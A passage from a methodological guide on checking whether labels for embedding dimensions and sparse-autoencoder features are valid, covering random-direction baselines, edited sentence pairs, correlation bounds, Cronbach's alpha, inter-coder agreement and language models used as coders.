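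Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and instead restricted the autoencoder, making its feature directions stay close to random starting points. GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 features from up to 15 texts, and a separate copy used the description to sort 50 texts that activated the feature from 50 that did not. Accuracy was 90 per cent for ordinary features and 88 per cent for restricted ones.

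This result is less damaging than it first appears. "Close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting point, so up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length could still come from training. Training could also adjust when each feature was active. When the researchers fixed those activation weights at random values, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 70 per cent. This test is the closest counterpart to the random directions in the BERT reading experiment, and here the random versions did noticeably worse.

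Some measures do separate trained from untrained autoencoders. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several measures on two image collections. Two scores based on matching and one called TAPAScore dropped sharply for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations. Another measure was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

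None of these experiments used text embeddings, so a researcher should repeat the comparison on the study's own data by labeling perhaps 20 random directions and scoring those labels in the same way. If the average prediction score is 0.35 for coordinate labels and 0.33 for random-direction labels, the scores are no evidence that the coordinates are natural units, just as in the reading protocol.

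### When the same model names and judges

Suppose a language model is given texts full of exclamation marks and names the dimension "enthusiasm". A second copy of the model, asked to find enthusiasm in new texts, may also rely on exclamation marks. The label would then score well but mislead human readers. Korznikov and colleagues used one model both to write and to test labels, as did the study of random networks. Movva and colleagues used two models from the same company, which helps only a little if they make similar mistakes.

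Using a judge from another company reduces the risk. Rewording the label, for example as "the writer is excited about something", also helps, as does including texts that have only the cue or only the property, such as furious reviews with exclamation marks and delighted ones without them. If the correlation falls sharply on those texts, the label should mention punctuation.

### Repeating the analysis

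Repeating an analysis tests only the steps that are rerun. Iacus and Qi sorted their sixteen bits into three groups of bits that tend to be on together, and got identical groups with 20 random seeds. But they reran only the sorting algorithm, on bits they had already trained. When they retrained the bits, individual bits matched poorly between runs, as described earlier.

The effect of resampling the diaries also depends on the kind of dimension. Coordinate 482 stays the same, so resampling can only show whether a regression selects it again and whether its correlations with the word lists hold. A fitted direction or a learned feature can itself change from one sample to the next. There is no reason to expect coordinate 482 in one embedding model to be related to coordinate 482 in another.

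The researcher therefore has to match dimensions before comparing labels:

1. Score the same texts with both versions of the analysis.
2. Correlate every dimension in one version with every dimension in the other, ignoring the sign, because a direction can come out reversed.
3. Pair the dimensions so that the total correlation is as high as possible.
4. Recalculate the correlations for those pairs on other texts.

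The last step guards against chance matches. With 500 texts, the strongest of 1,024 unrelated coordinates would typically correlate with the old dimension at about 0.15. If the second model spreads the information over many coordinates, one can use ridge regression to predict the old dimension from all the new coordinates. A high held-out R² would show that the second model contains the same information, though not that it has a matching coordinate.

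One can then compare the profiles by correlating the old dimension's LIWC correlations with the new one's. The result should be compared with the figure for mismatched pairs, because overlapping word lists can make even unrelated dimensions look somewhat alike.

Testing the old label on the new dimension is better than comparing the wording of the old and new labels. Suppose the two versions of coordinate 88's dimension correlate at 0.80, and "missing someone" predicted scores on the original with a correlation of 0.34. If the label relates to both versions only through what they share, it should predict the new one at about 0.34 × 0.80, or 0.27. A result of 0.05 would mean that the label described the part of the original dimension that didn't repeat.

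This comparison is needed even when performance is stable. Iacus and Qi trained their binary codes on embeddings from five models. The codes kept between 92 and 95 per cent of each embedding's accuracy at identifying news topics, but the effective number of distinct patterns ranged from 521 to 6,489. The five codes evidently divided the same news quite differently.

### Why Cronbach's alpha is not the reliability of a label

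*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* reports what looks like a shortcut: an average *Cronbach's alpha* of 0.63 for embeddings of Reddit posts. Alpha is a standard reliability statistic for questionnaires:

α = N c̄ / (v̄ + (N − 1) c̄)

N is the number of items, v̄ is their average variance, and c̄ is the average covariance between pairs of items. Four questions about sadness, each with a variance of 1 and an average covariance of 0.3, give 1.2/1.9, or 0.63. Psychologists usually want at least 0.7.

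Alpha therefore measures how far a set of items rise and fall together, given how many there are. That suits a questionnaire, because its author wrote all the items to measure one property and adds up the answers. The Reddit study treats embeddings as the items. But nobody designed the coordinates of an embedding to measure the same property, and a researcher who labels one coordinate never adds it to the others.

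With so many items, alpha can also be high when the items barely correlate. If each of the 1,536 coordinates of OpenAI's embedding model counted as an item with the same variance, an average correlation of just 0.001 would give an alpha of 0.61. Alpha also depends on the choice of axes. After a rotation to principal components, the coordinates no longer covary and alpha is exactly 0, even though every cosine between texts stays the same. Reversing the sign of some of the original coordinates would also change alpha, and coordinates have no correct sign, unlike questionnaire items, which their authors know when to reverse.

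Alpha ranged from 0.57 for conscientiousness to 0.66 for openness. A post has the same embedding for every trait, so these differences presumably come from the models that the study trained to predict each trait. The formula for alpha doesn't include the label, so alpha is the same whether a component is called "neuroticism" or "politics". Testing whether a label is reliable requires repeating the process that produced it.

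In its analysis of neuroticism, the study also reports a correlation of 0.63 between politics words and a component, a separate result that happens to have the same value. Principal component analysis doesn't use personality scores, and neuroticism entered only through a lasso that chose which LIWC categories to examine. The correlation therefore shows that about 40 per cent of the component's variation is associated with political vocabulary, but not whether the component is related to neuroticism.

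The study treats 935,102 posts as independent, although they came from no more than 1,568 people, or about 600 posts each on average. A few people who post constantly about politics could strongly influence such a component. Repeating the analysis by resampling people instead of posts would show whether a similar component still appears.

### Moving to another collection

A label that passes every repeat of the test may still hold in only one collection, as the three unrelated themes of BERT's coordinate 221 showed. To check for this, the researcher keeps the dimension and the label fixed, embeds texts from a different source, and runs the prediction test on those texts alone. If the old and new texts were pooled, differences between the sources could create a correlation. New texts from the same sources, like those Iacus and Qi scored with their saved encoder, provide a weaker test.

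A drop in the correlation doesn't always mean that the label has failed. Suppose a dimension correlates with rated sadness at r = 0.40 in diaries, and sadness varies only half as much in business letters (u = 0.5). Even if the dimension responds to sadness in exactly the same way, the expected correlation is

r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²) = 0.21

A result near 0.20 would therefore be consistent with the label. If the result were near zero in several hundred letters, the label would apply only to diaries, and a researcher could not use the dimension as a sadness scale for both kinds of text.

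A label should also describe what the dimension measures, not how it relates to an outcome. Movva and colleagues found that speeches mentioning the national debt were more likely to come from Democrats, but all the speeches dated from 2005 to 2007, when a Republican was president. Under a Democratic president, the relationship could well reverse, which would make "Democratic speech" a wrong label for the feature even though "mentions the national debt" would still be correct.

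Changing one feature of the texts at a time makes it easier to tell why a label fails. If a dimension came from student diaries, the researcher might test its label on diaries by older people, then on letters, then on forum posts. The Reddit personality study used only one collection of texts, and it notes that its results may not carry over to other platforms or to clinical groups.

### Editing one property at a time

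Texts from different sources differ in many ways at once, but a researcher can edit a text so that very little changes except the named property. Coordinate 1 from the earlier example could represent sadness, the word "I" or night-time. Edits can separate these possibilities, as the following invented scores show:

| Text | What changed | Coordinate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel so alone tonight." | Nothing | 0.67 |
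| "I feel so happy tonight." | Sadness | 0.61 |
| "She feels so alone tonight." | First person | 0.12 |
| "I feel so alone this morning." | Time of day | 0.64 |
| "I feel so lonely tonight." | Wording only | 0.66 |

Removing the sadness lowers the score by 0.06, and removing the first person lowers it by 0.55. If the same pattern appeared in a few hundred texts, it would refute the label "sadness" and support "talking about oneself". The wording-only edit shows how much the score changes when the meaning stays the same. Unlike a correlation, this test shows whether changing the property changes the score. Masking emotion words, as in the spoken-diary study, is a cruder version of this test.

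Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, used edited pairs on a large scale. Their dataset, LDSP-10, contains 1,000 pairs of short sentences for each of nine properties, plus a control set of unrelated sentences. A Google language model wrote the pairs, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that over 99 per cent met their requirements. They embedded the sentences with BERT and two other models, averaging the token lists, and gave each coordinate an importance score:

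importance = 0.6 × (−log p) + 0.2 × M + 0.2 × |w|

Here p comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the coordinate shifts consistently from the first sentence to the second. M is the *mutual information* between the coordinate's value and the sentence's position in the pair, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The weight w comes from a classifier that keeps only the 20 most useful coordinates. All three parts are on a scale from 0 to 1.

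For negation, BERT's coordinate 544 scored 0.9987, and adding "not" tended to raise its value. The highest score in the control set was 0.3683, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. Karwa and Singh report that all coordinates had equivalent p-values in the control set, although chance alone should make them vary. Since the p-values could not separate the coordinates, the highest possible control score was presumably 0.4, close to the 0.3683 observed.

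One coordinate had an importance score of 0.8751 for synonyms, although the Wilcoxon test found no significant shift in any coordinate. This could happen if each property has its own scale from 0 to 1, because the smallest p-value would then get the maximum score even when it isn't significant. If so, an importance score can rank coordinates for one property, but it doesn't measure how strongly a coordinate responds.

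Classification accuracy is easier to interpret. A classifier using all 768 BERT coordinates distinguished negated from original sentences 99 per cent of the time. The 11 highest-ranked coordinates were enough for 95 per cent of that accuracy, while the 100 lowest-ranked ones gave only 58 per cent. So information about negation is fairly concentrated in a few coordinates. But it's less clear that these coordinates are specific to negation, because a classifier using the top 25 coordinates for *tense* identified negated sentences 91 per cent of the time. Even the top 25 from the control set, which should be an arbitrary selection, gave 91.5 per cent accuracy on tense.

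Some coordinates may track only sentence length. BERT's coordinate 692 is among the ten highest for both negation and intensifiers (such as "surprisingly" in "surprisingly easy"), and both edits add a word. In GPT-2, the top coordinates for intensifiers distinguished active from passive sentences 99 per cent of the time, and passive sentences are also longer. A better control for "not" would add a neutral word, as in "The project is now successful".

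Coordinate 544 isn't among the ten highest for pairs like "She passed the exam" and "She failed the exam", which reverse the meaning without adding "not". The label "contains 'not'" is therefore better supported than "negative meaning".

Synonym pairs gave weak results mainly because of how the test works, so the results don't show that BERT ignores synonymy. As Karwa and Singh explain, the test looks for coordinates that move in the same direction from the first sentence to the second, but synonyms such as "calming" and "soothing" have no natural order. BERT still identified whether a sentence came first or second in its pair 74 per cent of the time, perhaps because the language model that wrote the pairs tended to put the more common word first. Measuring the size of each shift, regardless of direction, would suit synonyms better.

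The three models also differ in how many top-ranked coordinates they need to reach 95 per cent of their full accuracy:

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "not" | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Present to past tense | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Adding an intensifier | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Active to passive voice | 30 | 1 | 263 |

A few coordinates can capture a property in one model, while in another the same property is spread over hundreds. Naming single coordinates may be reasonable for GPT-2's response to passive sentences, subject to the doubt about length, but it would not work for MPNet's.

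These sentences are only a few words long. Changing one word in a 57-word diary entry affects an average over all tokens much less, so a researcher would need more pairs or have to edit every sentence that expresses the property. To test the Reddit component that correlates with politics words, one could take posts like "I can't stop worrying about the election" and replace the election with an exam, then separately replace the worry with excitement. If only the first edit lowers the score, the component tracks politics and should not be labeled "neuroticism".

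## When human validation is needed and how to do it

Word lists, questionnaires and language-model ratings all connect a dimension to sadness indirectly. A dimension that correlates with the LIWC sadness score may not correlate with sadness itself, even if the LIWC score correlates with what human coders call sad, as a short calculation shows.

### What two correlations of 0.5 imply

Suppose a dimension D correlates at a = 0.5 with a word-list score L, and L correlates at b = 0.5 with coders' ratings of sadness, H. Nobody has compared D with H. If all three are standardised, one can split D and H into a part that follows the word list and a part that doesn't:

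D = aL + √(1 − a²) E

H = bL + √(1 − b²) F

E and F have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with L. Multiplying the two lines and averaging over texts gives

r(D, H) = ab + √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²) × r(E, F)

The two known correlations provide no information about r(E, F), which can be anything from −1 to 1. The correlation between the dimension and the ratings therefore lies between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

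which is 0.25 ± 0.75, or −0.5 to 1. The blog post *when is correlation transitive* gives this derivation and shows that both limits are attainable.

The diarists who were revising for an exam on depression show how the lower limit could arise. Some entries contain sadness words because of the exam, and others because the writer is sad. Suppose the word-list score is the sum of these two influences, each with a variance of 1, and they correlate at −0.5 because diarists absorbed in revision write less about their own troubles. The sum then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and each influence correlates with it at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A dimension that tracks the exam would correlate at 0.5 with the word-list score, and the score would correlate at 0.5 with sadness, but the dimension would correlate at −0.5 with sadness.

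Suppose a dimension correlates with a word list at a, and the list correlates with coders' ratings at b. The dimension is certain to correlate positively with the ratings only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If a and b are equal, both have to exceed 0.71. If a is 0.5, b has to exceed 0.87, which is a high correlation for a word list.

The lower limit is a worst case. The same post proves that if the three variables are "generic", meaning that nothing else is known about how they relate, the expected correlation is the product ab, which is 0.25 here. Two correlations of 0.3 would give an expected value of only 0.09.

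If a single underlying factor produces all three correlations, two of them can't be positive while the third is negative, as *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (2016) points out. In such a model, each correlation is the product of two loadings, so the product of all three correlations is a square and can't be negative. With a = b = 0.5, the possible range shrinks to between 0.25 and 1. But assuming a single factor more or less assumes that the label is correct. In the exam example, sadness words appear in the texts for two different reasons, which the word-list correlations alone would not reveal.

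Adding indirect sources narrows the range of possible correlations slowly. If several word lists and questionnaires together explain 16 per cent of the variation in the dimension and 40 per cent of the variation in the ratings, the correlation between the two is still uncertain by √(0.84 × 0.60), or 0.71, in either direction. If people code 300 of the texts, only sampling error remains, and an observed correlation of 0.40 would have a 95 per cent interval of about 0.30 to 0.49.

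### Why good predictions don't settle the matter

Embeddings can work well as inputs to a prediction but be poorly suited to measuring anything. Plisiecki calls this the *prediction-measurement gap*. The call-centre study by Jeong and colleagues shows what prediction scores can hide, although its measures were GPT-5.2 ratings of diaries rather than embedding dimensions.

Workers tended to report more stress on days when they mentioned other people more than usual (a coefficient of 0.23 per standard deviation). Workers who mentioned other people more on average were not reliably more stressed than their colleagues (0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.25). The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, but only the first describes how a person changes over time. To use a dimension to follow people over time, researchers should have coders rate several entries by the same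 person, because one entry per person can't show that the dimension picks up change.

The score being predicted can also be wrong. Jeong and colleagues had three clinicians review all 42 workers whom a model had misclassified as having high or low stress on a questionnaire. For false alarms, 53 per cent of the reasons the clinicians gave concerned the questionnaire, not the model. I would not lean heavily on that figure, 

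because the clinicians saw both the prediction and the questionnaire result before giving their reasons. For the 25 stressed workers whom the model missed, half of the reasons concerned the model, which tended to overlook "defensive positivity", or sounding cheerful under strain.

The same score may mean different things for different people, and a correlation calculated over everyone averages out these differences. Positive language was more strongly associated with lower stress among workers with marked depressive symptoms than among other workers. Only four of the 156 interactions tested, including this one, survived correction for multiple testing.

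### When a label needs coders

People should code texts before anyone relies on a label in any of these situations:

- The label names a psychological state or a clinical sign. A program can check "contains 'not'", but not "hesitation", the name that Mekulu and colleagues gave to an axis in their dementia model.
- Decisions about people depend on the score. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* warns against using its directions to draw conclusions about individuals at all, and Jeong and colleagues recommend expert review for clinical uses.
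- The study compares groups or languages.
- Writers often express the property indirectly or ironically, as in "Great, another evening with the cat."
- The word lists, questionnaires and readings disagree, and a more modest label doesn't resolve the disagreement.

The need for human validation is easiest to underestimate when comparing groups. Suppose a dimension correlates at 0.5 with coded sadness in both English and Korean diaries, but Korean entries score 0.4 standard deviations higher than equally sad English entries. The Korean writers would then have a higher average score even if both groups were equally sad, and the two correlations would not reveal this bias. Detecting it requires coders who apply the same scale to both languages.

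Stopping at triangulation may be reasonable in exploratory work. In *Beyond standardization*, Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues (2025) reviewed 789 studies that used topic models, which find groups of words that occur together and estimate how much each text is about each group. They found no agreed way to validate the results. They argue that human coding can't serve as a ready-made standard when the categories emerge from the analysis, and they recommend qualitative checks and detailed reporting instead. In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) also accept that exploration may need less validation than measurement.

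This argument is weaker once a researcher has written down a label such as "missing someone", with a definition and a counterexample, because coders can then rate texts against it. The time needed is also manageable for a single label. At a minute per text, two coders need ten hours between them to rate 300 texts, while all 1,024 coordinates would take more than 10,000 hours. A sensible compromise is to leave most labels tentative and have people code texts for the one or two that the conclusions depend on.

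Few researchers seem to do even that. Ying and colleagues examined 20 political science articles that mentioned topic models, and 11 reported only word lists as evidence of what the topics meant. In Ying and colleagues' own data, a topic with top words such as "health", "care", "coverage" and "medicaid" might be about healthcare or about reproductive rights, and a finding that female politicians discuss it more would mean something different in each case.

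### Rating, choosing and spotting the intruder

Blind rating gives the most information. For the invented coordinate 88, a researcher could draw 30 new diary entries from each tenth of the score range, with at most one per student. Two coders would independently rate all 300 entries from 0 to 3 for missing someone, and separately for the rival labels, loneliness and family talk. If the coordinate correlates at 0.40 with rated loneliness and 0.25 with rated missing someone, the label should change.

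*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) describes useful preparation for such coders. Its three annotators received a handbook with definitions and examples of scale points and practised on 20 items at a joint meeting. The researchers left these items out of the analysis.

Having more than one coder rate the texts also makes it possible to estimate the noise in the ratings. If two coders' ratings correlate at 0.60, their average has a reliability of 2 × 0.60 / 1.60, or 0.75. Even a perfect dimension would correlate with that average at only √0.75, or 0.87. A third coder would raise this maximum only to 0.90, so it's usually better to use the extra hours to rate more texts.

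Choosing between two texts is easier than using a scale. Coders see the label and a random pair of entries, and pick the one that fits better. The researcher counts how often they pick the entry with the higher score. Guessing gives 50 per cent. If coders pick the higher-scoring entry in 70 of 100 pairs, the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

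If 70 of 100 human choices match the scores, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the match rate runs from 60 to 78 per cent. This is clearly better than guessing, but the estimate is imprecise. If scores and judgements both follow a bell curve, the expected match rate is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is their correlation. A match rate of 70 per cent then corresponds to a correlation of 0.59, with an interval from about 0.32 to 0.77. Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points takes roughly 320 pairs. Each entry should appear in only one pair.

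The same pairs can test a rival label. Suppose "missing someone" gives 70 matches and "loneliness" gives 66. The comparison depends only on the pairs where one label gives a match and the other doesn't. If "missing someone" gives the match in 14 of those pairs and "loneliness" in 10, the p-value is 0.54, so the test doesn't rule out "loneliness".

Intruder tasks, like the one Musil and Mareček used for word components, come from topic-model research. For a dimension of text embeddings, coders could be shown four high-scoring texts and one from the middle of the range, and asked which one doesn't belong. Guessing would be right one time in five, so 13 correct answers in 40 sets would be just enough to rule out guessing. That result would show only that the high-scoring texts have something in common. Random directions in BERT also produced coherent top texts, so the success rate needs to be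 compared with the rate for random directions.

Ying and colleagues extended the intruder task and added tasks that test the researcher's labels. A label task adapted for embeddings might show coders a diary entry with four labels, three from dimensions on which the entry scores high and one from a dimension on which it scores low. If coders can't find the label that doesn't fit, at least some of the labels are too vague or wrong.

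### How much coders should agree

Raw agreement can be misleading when a property is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 100 texts as sad:

| | Coder B: sad | Coder B: not sad |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: sad | 12 | 8 |
| Coder A: not sad | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 84 texts, which sounds good. But two people who marked 20 texts each at random would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieved:

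κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

Coder B also labelled sad only 12 of the 20 texts that coder A labelled sad, so the Cohen's kappa of 0.50 is a fairer summary of their agreement than the raw 84 per cent. With 100 texts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa is wide, at about 0.28 to 0.72.

In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026), a computational linguist and a clinical psychologist made 392 yes-or-no judgements about symptoms without seeing each other's answers or the embedding results. They agreed on 94.1 per cent of the judgements, with a kappa of 0.81, and a third person settled the disagreements. Kappa was lowest for withdrawal (0.69) and concentration (0.72), whereas agreement was perfect for the narrowly defined trauma symptoms. Reporting kappa for each property is therefore more useful than reporting a single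 overall figure.

Kappa can also be low when coders mostly agree. For the three clinicians who mostly preferred GPT-5.2's profiles to LIWC's, kappa was 0.170, while another statistic, Gwet's AC1, was 0.728. Both figures are consistent with the clinicians agreeing about 77 per cent of the time. They differ because the estimate of chance agreement is 72 per cent for kappa and 14 per cent for AC1. Kappa's estimate is high because people who nearly always pick the same option will usually agree by chance. Jeong and colleagues prefer AC1 for such lopsided choices. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by sampling texts so that the property is neither very rare nor nearly universal.

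Plisiecki suggests testing whether a direction is interpretable by having people annotate its nearest words, or other text evidence, without knowing what it should represent. The direction passes if the annotators reach "adequate" agreement. Plisiecki doesn't give a number, and a universal one would be hard to defend because the same percentage agreement can give different kappas. If two coders agree on 84 of 100 texts, kappa is 0.50 when each marks 20 texts and 0.68 when each marks 50.

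A threshold for agreement is also not enough, because a direction's nearest words can look coherent even when the direction explains very little, as in the questionnaire study of language models. The proposal would be more convincing if it included the same test on random directions and required a minimum correlation between blind ratings and scores across the whole range.

### Two direct checks from 2026

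Deng and Li (2026), in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, built directions for seven properties from opposed sets of words and applied them to posts on Keep, a Chinese fitness app. For two of the properties, three scholars of digital health coded posts by hand. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the coding:

| Property | Posts | Direction | Word counts | Posts containing a listed word |
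|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal specificity | 518 | 0.895 | 0.733 | 32.4% |
| Physical and emotional state | 536 | 0.850 | 0.161 | 9.7% |

These correlations are impressive, and most studies lack this kind of comparison. The word counts used the same short word lists as the directions, so they are a weak stand-in for a full lexicon. For physical and emotional state, the reported p-value is consistent with a correlation over all 536 posts, including the 90 per cent that contain no listed word. With so many posts tied at zero, the correlation for word counts couldn't have been higher than about 0.51, whatever the words were.

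The three coders weren't fully independent of the method, because they had earlier helped choose the words that define the directions. The check also included only posts that contained a measurable goal or described a bodily or emotional state, so it shows that the directions rank relevant posts well, but not that they give sensible scores to posts about something else.

Deng and Li say that the results don't validate the other five properties, and the bound from the start of this section suggests they are right to be cautious. Across the app's users, the score for "mastery experience" (having succeeded at something) correlates at 0.894 with the score for physical and emotional state. If that also held in the coded posts, the mastery score would have to correlate at 0.52 or more with the coders' judgements of physical and emotional state. The mastery score may well measure mastery too, but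 coders would have to rate both properties in the same posts to show that the two scores are distinct.

Elce, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Individual traits and experiences predict the content of dreams*, collected 1,687 dream reports from 207 Italian adults. They had three language models rate each report on 16 properties, such as bizarreness and emotional intensity, and used the median rating as the score. To check the scores, they had four trained raters rate some of the same dreams. The raters' scores correlated with the models' at 0.627 to 0.999, depending on the property, about as closely as the raters agreed with one another. They also compared the models' scores with people's ratings of their own dreams in a separate group. These correlations were lower, averaging 0.65 and ranging from 0.319 to 0.847.

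Those checks cover the language-model ratings. Elce and colleagues also used word embeddings to sort vocabulary into 51 groups. Three of the researchers and GPT-4o named the groups by reading the words, calling one "thriller" and another "drama". The relationships among the groups were moderately similar in a second set of dreams (0.55), which shows stability but doesn't show that readers would call the dreams in the "thriller" group thrillers. The agreement figures for the 16 rated properties don't apply to these names.

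### Language models as coders

The dream study suggests that language models can do a large part of the coding. They are also consistent, although this doesn't make their ratings valid. When Jeong and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five times on the same diaries, the reliability of a single run averaged 0.94, and a Google model gave workers average scores very similar to GPT-5.2's.

Without human coding, a language model's ratings are another form of indirect evidence, and the same bound applies. If a dimension correlates at 0.5 with the model's ratings and those correlate at 0.65 with people's, the dimension's correlation with people's ratings could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.98. If the model's ratings correlate at 0.90 with people's, the range is 0.07 to 0.83, so the correlation must be positive. A model can therefore replace human raters much more safely once someone has shown that it agrees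 with them very closely on this property, in this kind of text.

A practical approach is for people to code a random sample while the model codes everything. Suppose the model marks 30 per cent of 12,000 entries as sad. In a random sample of 300, it marks 29 per cent and people mark 22 per cent. Subtracting the 7-point difference from 30 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 23 per cent. To compare groups, people need to code a random sample from each one, because the model may overcount sadness in one group but not in another.

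People should also code difficult texts, such as ironic ones and those on which the model and the dimension disagree. The researcher should analyse these separately from the random sample, because including them would make both the model and the dimension look worse than they are on ordinary texts.

### What coders can't see

Human coders can agree with one another because they share a prejudice, such as the one about dialect in the toxicity example. Their training also affects what they notice. When Jeong and colleagues asked which properties mattered most for judging stress, the psychiatrist tended to choose emotions such as anxiety, while the two clinical psychologists put more weight on work and physical complaints. Coders with different backgrounds will probably agree less, but their disagreements can show that a label covers more than one thing.

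Like the raters of the Reddit comments, coders see only what a text expresses. This may partly explain the gap between the trained raters and the dreamers, although the two comparisons used different people and dreams. To validate a label such as "feels sad", the researcher therefore also has to ask the writers how they feel, preferably at the time of writing.
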